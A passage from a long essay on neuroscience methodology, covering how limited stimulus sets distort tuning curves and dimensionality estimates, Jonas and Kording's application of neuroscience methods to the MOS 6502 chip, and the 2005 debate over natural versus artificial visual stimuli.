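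Part of the context is the animal's own brain activity. Olshausen cites estimates that the relay from the eyes supplies less than 5% of the excitatory input to the middle layer of V1, where that signal arrives, and that ongoing activity in the surrounding population can account for 80% of the variance in a single neuron's response. So $y$ may change from trial to trial even when the picture stays the same. The measured slope is then an average over unrecorded internal states, and the remaining variation looks like noise.

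Bae and colleagues simulated the consequences for noise correlation, a common measure of how much two neurons' responses vary together when the stimulus is the same. They gave the whole population a shared internal rhythm and presented pictures of dogs alternately during its upswing and downswing. The average correlation between neurons tuned to dogs was 0.371, compared with 0.097 without the rhythm. A researcher who didn't know about the rhythm would attribute the difference to shared noise.

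A simulation without any internal rhythm produced a similar result because the researcher's categories were too coarse. The neurons responded differently to different breeds, but the researcher treated every picture of a dog as a repeat of the same stimulus. The correlation was 0.275, against 0.099 for neurons that did not distinguish breeds. The excess came from the neurons' responses to breed, which the label "dog" left out.

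### The number of possible stimuli

Experimenters can test for interactions by varying all the properties together, but the number of combinations grows very fast. Six properties with ten values each give a million stimuli. At one second per stimulus, showing each one once would take more than eleven days without a break, and each would have to be repeated because neurons' responses are noisy.

Trying every possible image is out of the question. Olshausen's example is a patch of 8 by 8 pixels in which each pixel has one of 64 shades of grey. Each pixel takes 6 bits, so the patch takes 384, and the number of different patches is

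$$2^{384} \approx 4 \times 10^{115}$$

An animal that had seen a billion of these patterns every second since the Big Bang would have seen about $4 \times 10^{26}$. Each pattern covers a patch smaller than most computer icons and has no colour or movement. The 9,500 patterns that Tang and colleagues drew were a very large set by the field's standards.

But the problem is less hopeless than the figure suggests, because most of these patches look like random speckle and many differ by only a shade or two in a single pixel. If a neuron responds similarly to similar images, a researcher can test some and estimate its responses to the rest. That is why 36 directions of drift were enough for a tuning curve. Researchers don't worry that a neuron recorded at 40 and 50 degrees might do something completely different at 45.

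But researchers can reliably fill in responses only between stimuli they have tested. Recordings at 40 and 50 degrees are good evidence of how a neuron responds at 45 degrees, but very little evidence of how it responds to a curve. Smooth responses also create a problem when researchers study many neurons together, because a set of similar stimuli can produce only a limited variety of activity.

### When the stimuli vary in too few ways

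Researchers who record hundreds or thousands of neurons often treat the firing rates as coordinates. With 100 neurons, the response to each stimulus is one point in a space of 100 dimensions. They use principal component analysis to find the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. If a few directions account for nearly all the variation, the researchers call the activity low-dimensional.

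The number of stimuli puts a ceiling on the answer. Two points always lie on a line and three always lie on a plane. In general, once the average response has been subtracted, the responses to $K$ stimuli add up to zero, so the last is fixed by the others and they can span at most $K-1$ dimensions. Eight gratings can reveal no more than seven dimensions, whether the researcher records ten neurons or ten million. (This counts one average response per grating. Following the activity over time gives more points.)

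Adding more gratings raises the limit, but neurons respond almost identically to gratings that are closely spaced, so the extra ones reveal little. In *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) described a limit that takes this into account, which they call neuronal task complexity. It is roughly the number of clearly different activity patterns that could appear during an experiment.

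Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, worked the limit out for monkeys reaching towards targets. A reach lasts for a time $T$, and the pattern of activity needs a time $\tau$ to change appreciably, so the number of new directions the activity can turn in is proportional to $T/\tau$. The direction of the reach covers a full circle, $2\pi$ radians, and the pattern changes appreciably over an angle $\Delta$, which is about the width of a typical tuning curve. Each of the two ratios comes with a constant of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, and multiplying them gives the neural task complexity, or NTC:

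$$\text{NTC} = \frac{2}{\pi} \cdot \frac{T}{\tau} \cdot \frac{2\pi}{\Delta} = \frac{4T}{\tau\Delta}$$

The team proved that the dimensionality $D$ of the average activity cannot exceed either this number or the number of recorded neurons, $M$:

$$D \leq \min\{M, \text{NTC}\}$$

They measured $D$ with the participation ratio, the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along each component. The ratio is 5 if five components share the variance equally, and close to 1 if one component has nearly all of it.

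In one monkey, the reaches lasted 600 milliseconds, $\tau$ was 126 milliseconds and $\Delta$ was 1.82 radians, so the limit was 10.5. The results for both animals were:

| | Recorded neurons | Task complexity | Measured dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey H | 109 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Monkey G | 42 | 8.6 | 4.6 |

The measured dimensionality is far below the number of neurons but fairly close to the limit set by the task. It barely changed when the team discarded up to two thirds of monkey H's neurons, or half of monkey G's, and looked at separate parts of the reaches. They predict that recording all of the roughly 500 million neurons in a macaque's motor cortex would not raise monkey H's dimensionality above 10.5, if the unrecorded neurons are like the recorded ones.

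Gao and colleagues conclude that motor cortex activity is about as complex as the task allows. That seems a little strong for monkey G, whose activity filled just over half of the available dimensions. The limit also depends on $\tau$ and $\Delta$, which come from the neurons, so it can be low because the activity changes slowly as well as because the task is easy. Still, the calculation gives researchers a new way to interpret low dimensionality. If $D$ is close to the number of neurons, they should record more neurons. If it is close to the task complexity, they need a richer task. They have evidence that the circuit itself restricts the activity only when $D$ is well below both.

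This matters because neural activity is very often found to be low-dimensional. In the 20 experiments the team reviewed, on macaques, rodents and insects, a few dimensions typically captured much of the variation in dozens or hundreds of neurons. According to *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, some neuroscientists have argued that the visual cortex reduces the dimensionality of images to produce a stable description of what matters for behaviour. A simple stimulus set would make the activity look low-dimensional whether or not the cortex does this. *How the brain might work* (2017) raises the same doubt about laboratory tasks, many of which an animal could solve with a single linear transformation of what it senses.

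The theory also gives some support to the older experiments. If activity is spread widely across neurons, the number of neurons a researcher needs to record to get its overall shape right grows only with the logarithm of the task complexity. Recording a hundred neurons can therefore give a reasonably accurate picture of what millions are doing during a simple task, but not of what they do in general.

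### Richer stimuli, more dimensions

If simple stimuli limit the dimensionality of neural responses, showing richer stimuli to the same neurons should raise it. Cowley, Smith and colleagues (2016) tested this with drifting gratings and then with movies in *Stimulus-Driven Population Activity Patterns in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*. Responses to two gratings 30 degrees apart occupied 1.62 times as many dimensions as responses to one. The factor would have been 2 if the two sets of responses had shared no dimensions, and 1 if they had shared all of them.

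They then showed two monkeys a movie of gratings, a movie of natural scenes and a movie of random noise, while recording 61 neurons in one animal and 81 in the other. To account for 90% of the variance in the movies' pixels, they needed 24 dimensions for the gratings, 64 for the natural scenes and 459 for the noise. In both animals, the neural responses also had the fewest dimensions for the gratings and the most for the noise. Differences in overall firing can't explain this, since the natural movie produced the highest firing rates but not the most dimensions.

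The noise movie produced the most dimensions, but the neurons' firing rates varied less during it than during either of the other movies. A stimulus set can be extremely varied and still contain little that makes the neurons respond strongly, so higher dimensionality does not always make a stimulus set better.

Stringer and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, studied the question on a much larger scale in mice, recording about 10,000 V1 neurons at a time while the animals saw some 2,800 natural images. They reported that the variance of the $n$th principal component of the responses was proportional to $1/n$. The second component had half the variance of the first and the tenth had a tenth, with no sharp cutoff. The pattern remained when they removed the correlations between pixels that natural images have, so those correlations alone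 did not explain it.

They also worked out how slow the decline can be. If the variance falls as $n^{-\alpha}$ and the stimuli vary along $d$ dimensions, then

$$\alpha \geq 1 + \frac{2}{d}$$

for any population that responds smoothly. With a slower decline, tiny changes in the stimulus could produce large changes in the activity. The limit is strict for simple stimuli and loosens as they become more varied:

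| Dimensions of the stimulus set | Smallest possible $\alpha$ | Variance of tenth component relative to first |
|---|---|---|
| 1, such as the angle of a grating | 3 | 1/1,000 |
| 4 | 1.5 | about 1/32 |
| 8 | 1.25 | about 1/18 |

For photographs, which vary in very many ways, the limit approaches 1. When mice saw stimuli with fewer dimensions, the variance fell faster, as the theory requires. With gratings that differ only in angle, the tenth component is so small that a researcher might well dismiss it as noise, and would then mistake the simplicity of the stimuli for simplicity in V1.

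The figure for natural images needs correcting. Pospisil and Pillow showed that Stringer's statistical method makes the decline look slower than it is, and reanalysed the natural-image recordings with a method that avoids this bias. They found that the curve needs two exponents, about 0.5 for the first ten components and about 1.2 for the rest. The version published in 2025 keeps this two-part description. On their estimate, 357 components capture 75% of the variance, whereas a steady $1/n$ decline would need 902.

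So V1 is not exactly at the theoretical limit, although Stringer and colleagues had thought it was. The limit itself still holds, because it concerns the later components and an exponent of 1.2 is above 1. It also takes hundreds of components to explain three quarters of the variance in V1's code, far more than the handful that researchers have found with simple tasks.

### What more data can fix

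Repeating the same stimuli or recording more neurons cannot correct any of the four errors. A researcher who shows the curve-preferring neuron the same straight lines a hundred times as often will cut the standard error to a tenth, and will become more confident in the wrong conclusion that the neuron is a pure orientation detector.

Adding stimuli of the same kind helps in two cases. When two properties are only partly correlated, a larger set contains more exceptions that help separate them. When the stimuli are few and far apart, adding some in between can reveal more dimensions, until the spacing is finer than the neurons' tuning. But adding more straight lines on a blank screen won't test curves or textured backgrounds, and adding more pinches with the same forceps won't separate pain from texture.

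The researcher has to change the kind of stimulus, but the data may not show that this is necessary. Two useful warning signs are dimensionality close to the task's limit and a part of the response that repeats reliably from trial to trial but that no tested property explains. The curve-preferring neuron would have shown neither sign, because orientation perfectly explained its responses to straight lines.

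## Neuroscience methods applied to a microprocessor

Researchers may be unable to tell from the data that a result is misleading, but they can test the method that produced it on a system they already understand, as Bae and colleagues did with artificial networks. The best-known such test used a computer chip, and the idea goes back to an essay about a broken radio.

### A biologist and a radio

Yuri Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. His field was publishing about 10,000 papers a year, but he had the impression that biologists understood the process less as they learned more facts about it. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), he followed his high-school mathematics teacher's advice to try an approach on a problem with a known solution. He chose a transistor radio with about a hundred components, roughly the number of molecules in a fairly complex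 signalling pathway in a cell.

Lazebnik imagined biologists buying many identical radios, sorting the parts by shape and colour, and removing them one at a time to see whether the music stopped. A lucky postdoc finds an essential wire leading to a long metal rod, and names the rod the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory then finds that the radio can play without the rod but needs a graphite object, called the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until somebody discovers a switch that determines which part the radio needs.

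The rod and the graphite object are presumably antennas for different wavebands. If so, both groups did their experiments correctly, and each found the part that mattered at the switch position it happened to use.

A list of essential parts would help the biologists replace a burnt-out component, but not find several adjustable components that were slightly out of tune, because those would look the same and have the same connections as before. Lazebnik thought an engineer could still fix the radio, because engineers have a standard, quantitative language for describing circuits, and he wanted biologists to develop one too.

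Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, made the same joke about neuroscience. His imaginary scientists study a computer with electrodes, a heat camera and hammer blows. One of them finds a point in the arithmetic circuits that is active for certain numbers and concludes that it must be a "number representation area". But Lazebnik and Brown both made up their scientists' results.

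### How the chip works

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64 and almost identical to the one in the Atari games console. A team called Visual6502 had already dissolved the casing of several chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the connections between 3,510 transistors, not counting 1,018 that only hold wires at a default voltage. A simulation built from these connections is accurate enough to run commercial games. It gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

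Each transistor is a switch, and together the transistors repeat a simple cycle. The chip fetches an instruction from memory. The instruction is a number that stands for an operation such as "add", and a circuit called the decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. Some of those parts are registers, which hold one byte each. One register, the accumulator, collects the results of arithmetic. A clock signal synchronizes the chip's parts, and a read-write signal sets whether the chip is reading from memory or writing to it.

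The arithmetic is done by an adder, which works in columns like a child adding on paper, except that the digits are binary. In each column it takes one digit from each number, $a$ and $b$, and the carry $c$ from the column before. It produces a digit $s$ to write down and a new carry $c'$, so that

$$a + b + c = 2c' + s$$

Each column consists of a few logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Eight columns add two bytes.

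A game is a list of instructions in memory. Donkey Kong and Space Invaders use the same adder, registers and decoder, and no part of the chip is specific to either game. Ideally, neuroscience methods applied to the chip would produce something like this description, and researchers can check each result against it.

Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". The chip started each game and ran it without a player, because the simulation was too slow for play, at 1,000 clock cycles per second, and nobody had reconstructed the hardware that handles the controls.

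### Breaking one transistor at a time

Neuroscientists often study damaged brains to find out what the damaged part does. In rats, for example, damage to the hippocampus reliably interferes with recognising objects, as The Economist explained in its article on the chip experiment, *Through a glass, darkly* (2017). Jonas and Kording did the equivalent for every transistor on the chip. They forced each one permanently on, rather than removing it, and checked whether the chip still got far enough to draw the first frame of each game.

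| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The numbers add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has, so one of them must be slightly off.)

The 186 transistors whose removal stopped only one game are about 5% of the total. A researcher who knew nothing about chips might call some of them Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording suggested the name as a joke and called the finding "grossly misleading", because these transistors belong to simple circuits such as adders. Each happened to be necessary for starting up only one of the three games.

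As with the neurons and the truck unit, the label depends on what the experimenter tested. If Jonas and Kording had added a fourth game, some of the Donkey Kong transistors would probably have been necessary for that game too, and some of the 1,565 whose removal was harmless might have been labeled specific to it. Adding games can reduce the number of transistors needed for every game and increase the number needed for at least one, now 1,946, but never the reverse.

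Damage to an important part can also go unnoticed. Suppose a fault stops the adder from carrying a 1 from its fourth column to its fifth. The chip still adds 3 and 4 correctly, but it adds 9 and 8 and gets 1, because the lost carry was worth 16. A game that needs no such sum while starting up will start normally, and the experimenter will record the fault as harmless. Forcing a transistor on also changes nothing if it is already on throughout the start-up, however important it is. So the chip may still need some of the 1,565 transistors that had no effect on these three start-ups when forced on.

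Breaking parts one at a time also hides contributions that appear only when several parts fail together. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) found this in a small network that played Space Invaders.

### Tuning to brightness

Jonas and Kording counted each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike. To draw tuning curves, they plotted each transistor's switching rate against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. They used Space Invaders because its few colours were spread most evenly across the range of brightness.

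A small number of transistors were strongly tuned. Some had a single smooth peak, like a V1 neuron's orientation curve, and others had more complicated curves. The paper shows five, and Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that none of these is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. They suspected that the tuning reflected different stages of the game. If the screen tends to be brighter at one stage, any transistor that is more active at that stage will look tuned to brightness. Concluding that the transistor responds to brightness would be the same error as confusing painfulness with the texture of the forceps.

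It is a good warning, but the comparison with orientation tuning isn't quite fair. Zhu and colleagues chose the angles of their gratings and shuffled them, so the angle could not change systematically over the session. Jonas and Kording used whatever brightness the game produced, and brightness is part of the system's output, not its input. Their test is closer to recording from an animal that moves freely and correlating a neuron's firing with one of the animal's movements. They also picked their five examples from 3,510 transistors, and in a group that large a few are likely to look well tuned to almost any variable.

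### Correlations and rhythms

Neuroscientists have found that pairs of neurons can be almost uncorrelated even though the population as a whole is strongly coordinated. Jonas and Kording found the same pattern in 64 transistors during the first 100 milliseconds of Space Invaders. Most pairs were very weakly correlated or uncorrelated, but a model that treated the transistors as independent badly mispredicted how many would switch at once.

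Weak correlations can have this effect because they add up. If $N$ transistors vary equally and each pair has a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the total number switching is larger than it would be for independent transistors by a factor of

$$1 + (N-1)\rho$$

With 64 transistors and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is about 4. This follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for neurons, transistors or anything else. Neuroscientists often hope to learn from such statistics how neurons interact, but a chip with very simple interactions produced remarkably similar statistics.

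Jonas and Kording also averaged the switching within several regions of the chip, much as an electrode or a brain scanner averages over many neurons. As in brain recordings, each region had its own rhythms, and the power at each frequency roughly followed a power law. Some neuroscientists take such a power law as a sign that the brain keeps itself near a tipping point between order and disorder, but nobody designed the 6502 to operate near one. Its rhythms come from the repetition in its work, and their particular frequencies reveal little about what it computes. Jonas and Kording had expected a chip's frequency spectrum to have much sharper peaks.

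### Which parts influence which

The regional averages also allowed them to try Granger causality, a common way of estimating which brain areas influence which. It asks whether the past of one signal, $X$, helps to predict another signal, $Y$, better than the past of $Y$ does alone:

$$Y_t = \sum_k a_k Y_{t-k} + \sum_k b_k X_{t-k} + \text{error}$$

$X$ "Granger-causes" $Y$ if including the terms with $b_k$ improves the prediction. The name is misleading, because a third signal that drives $X$ first and $Y$ slightly later will produce the same result even if $X$ has no effect on $Y$. Jonas and Kording used a version that accounts for the other recorded regions, but it can't correct for anything they left out.

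They chose five regions whose functions they knew. These included two parts of the decoder and an area with the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero. The chip's design provides the answers:

| Result | Correct? |
|---|---|
| The decoder affects the status bits | Yes |
| The decoder affects the registers | Yes |
| The registers affect the accumulator | Yes |
| The two parts of the decoder communicate (in Donkey Kong) | No |
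| The accumulator does not affect the registers (in Pitfall) | No |

Three out of five isn't bad, but a researcher without the circuit diagram wouldn't know which three to believe.

Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, ran a stricter test on the same chip and games, looking at pairs of transistors instead of whole regions. To find the true causal links, they changed the state of one transistor, ran the simulation for half a clock cycle, and noted which other transistors behaved differently than in an undisturbed run. In the first stretch of recording, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs had a causal link.

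When true links are this rare, a method can look good but be nearly useless. If it found all 300 links and wrongly flagged 10% of the other pairs, it would raise about 3,600 false alarms, and more than 90% of the pairs it flagged would be unlinked. Wang and Kording therefore measured average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged pairs that are truly linked, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Granger causality scored 0.13 on Donkey Kong, no better than plain correlation. It scored 0.81 on another measure, which hardly penalises false alarms when so many pairs are unlinked.

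They then trained a neural network on examples of linked and unlinked pairs from half of the transistors, and tested it on the other half. It scored 0.48 on Donkey Kong and did about as well on Pitfall and Space Invaders, which were not in its training data. So the recordings contain a lot of information about cause and effect that the standard methods don't extract. But training the network required a huge number of pairs already labeled as linked or unlinked, which nobody has for a brain. And even a perfect list of links would only be a better wiring diagram, which would not show that some of the linked transistors form an adder.

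### Six components and 25 signals

Jonas and Kording also analysed all 3,510 transistors at once. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of activity $X$ as the product of two smaller ones:

$$X \approx WH$$

One of the small tables describes a few patterns of activity over time, and the other describes how strongly each transistor takes part in each pattern. All the entries are zero or positive, so patterns can add up but not cancel. The method is data-driven, but the researcher has to set the number of patterns. Jonas and Kording chose six because it gave the most easily interpreted results.

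They compared the six patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One pattern closely followed the chip's clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the read-write signal. These are real features of the chip, and the algorithm found them without labels.

But the analysis didn't identify what the patterns represented. Jonas and Kording recognised the clock by comparing the patterns with a recording of it, and they showed the most interpretable of 150 possible matches. A neuroscientist would compare the patterns with whatever had been measured during the experiment, such as the animal's speed or the picture on the screen, and might well accept the best match among those measurements.

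Jonas and Kording thought that finding the clock gave little insight into how the processor processes information. That seems a bit harsh on the method to me, since any textbook account of a processor includes a clock.

### Is a chip too unlike a brain?

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop at MIT, some of the audience loved it and others told him he was attacking a straw man. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports both reactions, along with objections from the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski. Unlike a chip, a brain responds variably, has spare circuits that take over when others fail, and rewires itself whenever it learns. Sejnowski also said that in the brain "the software is the hardware", whereas a chip runs any program on the same hardware.

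Jonas and Kording had argued that many of the chip's differences from a brain should make it easier to analyse. It has one kind of transistor, no randomness and few modules, and an experimenter can manipulate any part of it. This is a good answer on noise and size, but it doesn't deal with software, which makes some methods less suitable for a chip than for a brain. SelfAwarePatterns' *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017) compares breaking a processor to see what happens to Donkey Kong with damaging a person's brain to see whether they can still play it. It also points out that damage to a specific brain region very often causes a specific loss, which is not what Jonas and Kording found on the chip. But they broke single transistors, while a brain region contains many neurons. They accepted that breaking something larger, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly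 separate functions.

A neuroscientist's essay, *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, explains why software matters so much. Engineers designed the layers of a computer to be independent, so transistor designers hardly had to think about video games. Brains have no such separation. Learning gradually adjusts the connections between neurons according to how well the whole animal does, so the activity of single neurons can come to track things that matter to the animal. The essay makes the same argument about large language models (LLMs), because training also adjusts the whole network gradually.

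This is a good reason to find a face cell more believable than a Donkey Kong transistor. It also means Jonas and Kording went too far when they saw little reason to expect their methods to be more meaningful on brains. But the reason to believe in the face cell comes from knowing how brains develop, not from a tuning curve or a lesion. The chip shows that these results can occur in a system where the obvious interpretation is wrong, though not how often that happens in a brain.

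Another complaint is that Jonas and Kording used the methods naively. They more or less agreed, and described their work as a check on naive use. They ran each analysis separately and compared the result with the known answer. Nobody gave the simulation to a team of neuroscientists and let them plan the next experiment, so the question in the paper's title remains open. Hubel and Wiesel discovered orientation tuning by following up an unexpected response. Similarly, someone who doubted the tuning to brightness could have changed the colours in the game's code and checked whether the transistors' activity changed.

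How badly the methods failed also depends on whether the goal is explanation or useful prediction, and the chip experiment is much more discouraging about explanation. Jonas and Kording wanted a description of how small circuits combine to carry out computations. The lesion results fall well short of that, but they accurately predict which faults will stop Donkey Kong from starting. Brown's imaginary scientists compare 25 working computers with 25 that have broken disk controllers, and learn to diagnose the fault without understanding the machine. Kamoun (2017), in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, argues that biologists can likewise edit genomes to change living things without deeply understanding them.

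### What three start-ups could show

The games were the stimulus set for this experiment. Jonas and Kording called them a "naturalistic behavior" of the chip, since people bought it to run commercial software. They also recognised that they had only simulated the games starting up, so many aspects of the chip's computation would not appear in the recordings and the six components could not reflect them.

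Jonas and Kording thought that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had been doing a simpler task, such as repeating the same mathematical operation at every step. If a lesion breaks the adder, a game shows only whether it still starts, while a program that only adds numbers gives a wrong answer, and the size of the error helps to locate the fault. If some sums come out 16 too low, the adder is losing the carry from its fourth column, and if they are 32 too low, from its fifth.

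Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, proposes going further and setting the inputs of small circuits directly. A logic gate with two inputs has only four possible combinations, and trying all four identifies the gate. The eight-column adder has 17 inputs, counting the first carry, which makes

$$2^{17} = 131{,}072$$

combinations. At one per clock cycle, the simulation could try them all in a little over two minutes. Nobody could do this with images, but few circuits on the chip need anything like as many tests as an image patch would.

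An experimenter who controlled the program would also control when a fault occurs, and this timing matters more than the 2017 experiment could show. Wang and Kording disturbed one transistor, number 452, at three moments. The disturbance affected many other transistors at one of those moments, and few or hardly any at the other two. The pattern was similar in all three games. An experimenter who had disturbed the transistor only once could have called it vital or irrelevant, depending on the moment chosen.

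So the study is at least as much an argument for controlled inputs as a warning against careless analysis. The argument is indirect, because Jonas and Kording predicted that the simpler programs would help but never ran them to compare the results with those from the games. The adder's arithmetic does make their prediction plausible.

Simple programs would also bring back the problem of choosing what to test. A program that only adds could reveal the adder in detail but very little about how the chip decides which instruction to run next. SelfAwarePatterns suggests testing lesions against the chip's general computing functions, which would cover more, but a researcher has to know, or guess, that the chip has such functions. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) concludes that the 6502 study needed a theory of which structures do what, not more data. Jonas and Kording said much the same. If they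 had not known that processors contain adders, the idea of an adder would have helped them most, because they could then have searched for one.

That is an argument for hypothesis-driven research, provided the hypothesis is good. Someone who believed the chip had a special circuit for gorillas could write two versions of Donkey Kong, with and without the gorilla, and would surely find transistors that switched more often in one of them. The experiment would be as carefully controlled as the one with the adder. To find the mistake, the researcher would have to try programs that use the same operations without drawing a gorilla.

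Neuroscientists can't load a one-instruction program into an animal. A vision researcher's closest equivalent is a simple stimulus such as a grating, but Jonas and Kording doubted that any task could be simple enough to engage only one aspect of the brain.

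## The dispute over natural and artificial stimuli

Vision researchers were arguing about the value of simple stimuli more than a decade before the chip experiment. In December 2005, *Nature Neuroscience* published two opposing essays one after the other. Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, pointed out that most ideas about sensory processing came from experiments with simple stimuli varied along a few properties. They argued that natural stimuli, such as photographs and films, were vital for progress. Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, thought natural images were too difficult to work with to be useful for exploring how vision works.

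The two sides had the same goal. Dan and Rust had just written a review, *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (2005), with Carandini, Demb, Olshausen, Gallant and others. Under its strict test, neuroscientists can say they know what the visual system does once they can predict its response to any stimulus, including natural ones. The two sides disagreed about how far the field was from passing this test and which stimuli would get it there.

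### The estimate of 85%

Olshausen and his colleague David Field estimated that about 85% of what V1 does under natural conditions was still not understood, and blamed five problems with the way neuroscientists studied it. Experimenters recorded mostly from large, active neurons. They tested these neurons with bars, spots and gratings. They preferred to report the cases where a theory worked, because those made a better story. They usually studied one neuron at a time, although each depends heavily on its neighbours. The resulting models predicted responses to natural scenes badly.

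The 85% comes from multiplying two rough numbers. The first is the share of V1 neurons that experimenters had adequately sampled. Olshausen estimated that experimenters missed 5 to 10% of neurons because the spikes were too small to detect, another 5 to 10% because the neurons did not respond to the stimuli, and 50 to 60% because the neurons fired too rarely. Allowing for overlap, he put the sampled share at 40%, which he considered generous.

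The figure for quiet neurons depends on how firing rates are distributed. Olshausen used an exponential distribution, in which most neurons are quiet and a few are very active. If the mean rate is 1 spike per second, the share of neurons that fire less often than $t$ spikes per second is

$$1 - e^{-t}$$

An experimenter who overlooks every neuron firing below 0.8 spikes per second will miss 55% of the neurons in V1. The remaining neurons average 1.8 spikes per second, so V1 will seem nearly twice as active as it is.

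The second number is how much of the variance in the sampled neurons' responses the models explained, which Olshausen put at 30 to 40%. The product is

$$0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.12 \quad \text{to} \quad 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$$

which leaves 84 to 88% unexplained.

The sampled share looks plausible. Zhu and colleagues, for example, analysed only 36% of the neurons they isolated, though their monkeys were anaesthetised. But multiplying the share of neurons sampled by the share of their responses that the models explain assumes that the models explain nothing about the unsampled neurons. If the models worked equally well for those neurons, the unexplained share would be 60 to 70%. The quiet, unsampled neurons could also be much harder to explain, but nobody had the recordings to find out, so the 85% is best read as a rough estimate of how much was unknown.

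Olshausen had some evidence himself that the models predicted badly. He and his colleagues in Charles Gray's laboratory showed anaesthetised cats several films, including *The Big Lebowski*. They mapped each V1 cell's receptive field with an artificial flickering pattern, then used the map to predict the cell's response to a film. In most cases the correlation between predicted and actual firing was well below 0.5, and even a correlation of 0.5 would explain only 25% of the variance. The correlations ranged from 0.03 for one cell to 0.79 for another.

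However, the team's simplified model left out response normalisation, in which the activity of neighbouring neurons scales a cell's response up or down. Olshausen's own diagram of the standard model included this step, though. Rust and Movshon objected to this kind of test in general.

### Rust and Movshon's defence of gratings

Rust and Movshon thought that the predictions had failed because researchers were testing an out-of-date model. The "old standard model", from about 1985, begins with a linear filter, which is a list of weights, one for each pixel of the image. Multiplying each pixel's brightness by its weight and adding up the results gives a large number when the image resembles the filter. A simple cell has one filter followed by a threshold. A complex cell has two filters, whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, and the model adds the squares of their outputs. If a grating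 at position $\phi$ produces $A\cos\phi$ from one filter and $A\sin\phi$ from the other, the sum is

$$A^2\cos^2\phi + A^2\sin^2\phi = A^2$$

so the cell responds equally wherever the stripes fall.

By 2005, researchers had found that this model needed at least five additions. Many cells need more than one or two filters. Cells adjust their sensitivity to the brightness, contrast and timing of whatever else is on the screen. They also adapt to recent contrast. Stimuli outside the receptive field suppress their responses. Over periods shorter than about 50 milliseconds, their spikes are not random in the way the model assumed.

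Rust and Movshon wrote that researchers had discovered all of these additions with artificial stimuli, not natural ones. They also knew of no one who had shown that the new standard model could not capture a V1 neuron's response to a natural stimulus.

Artificial stimuli have an impressive track record, but it would be stronger evidence if researchers had tried natural stimuli equally often. For decades nearly everyone had used bars, spots and gratings, so nearly all discoveries were bound to come from them, whichever kind of stimulus works better. The lack of counterexamples is even weaker evidence. Rust and Movshon acknowledged that nobody could yet fit the whole new model to a single cell, so nobody could have shown it failing. Olshausen's side had the same difficulty, because their poor predictions came from models without most of the known mechanisms and so could not show that V1 contained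 unknown ones.

Rust and Movshon had a better argument about what to do when a model fails. Suppose researchers manage to fit the complete model and it still predicts the wrong response to a photograph of a forest. The error shows that the model is missing something, but researchers can't tell what, because brightness, contrast, orientation and surroundings all vary together in the photograph. To find out, they have to design stimuli that change one of these at a time. Rust and Movshon therefore wanted researchers to build models with artificial stimuli and test them with natural ones.

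They made an exception for areas where little was known. In the higher visual areas, they wrote, natural stimuli might be the best or even the only way to begin, and controlled experiments could follow once there was a model to test. They believed V1 research had already reached that later stage.

That was probably too optimistic, since Tang and colleagues later found that many V1 cells prefer corners, curves and other complex patterns. But they drew their patterns by hand, so the discovery also supports Rust and Movshon's view that well-chosen artificial stimuli can reveal what is missing.

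Rust and Movshon also criticised a different use of natural images, in which researchers calculate which filters would process photographs best and compare them with real neurons. Field and Olshausen had done this by looking for a sparse code, which describes each image with only a few active filters. But which filters are best depends on the goal, and nobody knows what goal the brain's coding satisfies. Rust and Movshon expected no more than a qualitative resemblance between the calculated filters and real neurons. Later work by Wu and colleagues suggests that they underestimated the approach, since filters learned from photographs predicted the responses in Tang's recordings better than the standard striped ones. This doesn't prove that V1's code is optimised for sparseness, because a theory that assumes the wrong goal can still produce useful filters.

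### How photographs distort a receptive field

The most technical part of the dispute is about how to calculate a receptive field. The usual method starts with the spike-triggered average. An experimenter records from a neuron while presenting a long series of random images, collects the image that came just before each spike, and averages them. If the pixels vary independently, those that don't affect the neuron average out to grey, so the ones that do stand out.

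A model fitted to a neuron's responses to an artificial stimulus can predict its responses to similar stimuli very well. Carandini and colleagues give the example of a ganglion cell from a guinea pig's retina, recorded while a spot of light flickered at random. They built a model from 100 seconds of its responses, and it explained 81% of the variance in the response to a new random flicker. They warned that the model would quickly get worse if almost anything about the stimulus changed, such as its contrast, which changes all the time in a natural film.

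The model they used is a linear-nonlinear model, which is the same kind as the old model of a simple cell. The response is

$$r = f(w \cdot x)$$

where $x$ is the list of pixel values, $w$ is the filter, and $f$ turns the filter's output into a firing rate. If the stimuli follow a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero, the spike-triggered average is proportional to

$$Cw$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each pair of pixels varies together. When the pixels are independent and equally variable, $Cw$ is just a multiple of $w$, and the average reveals the filter.

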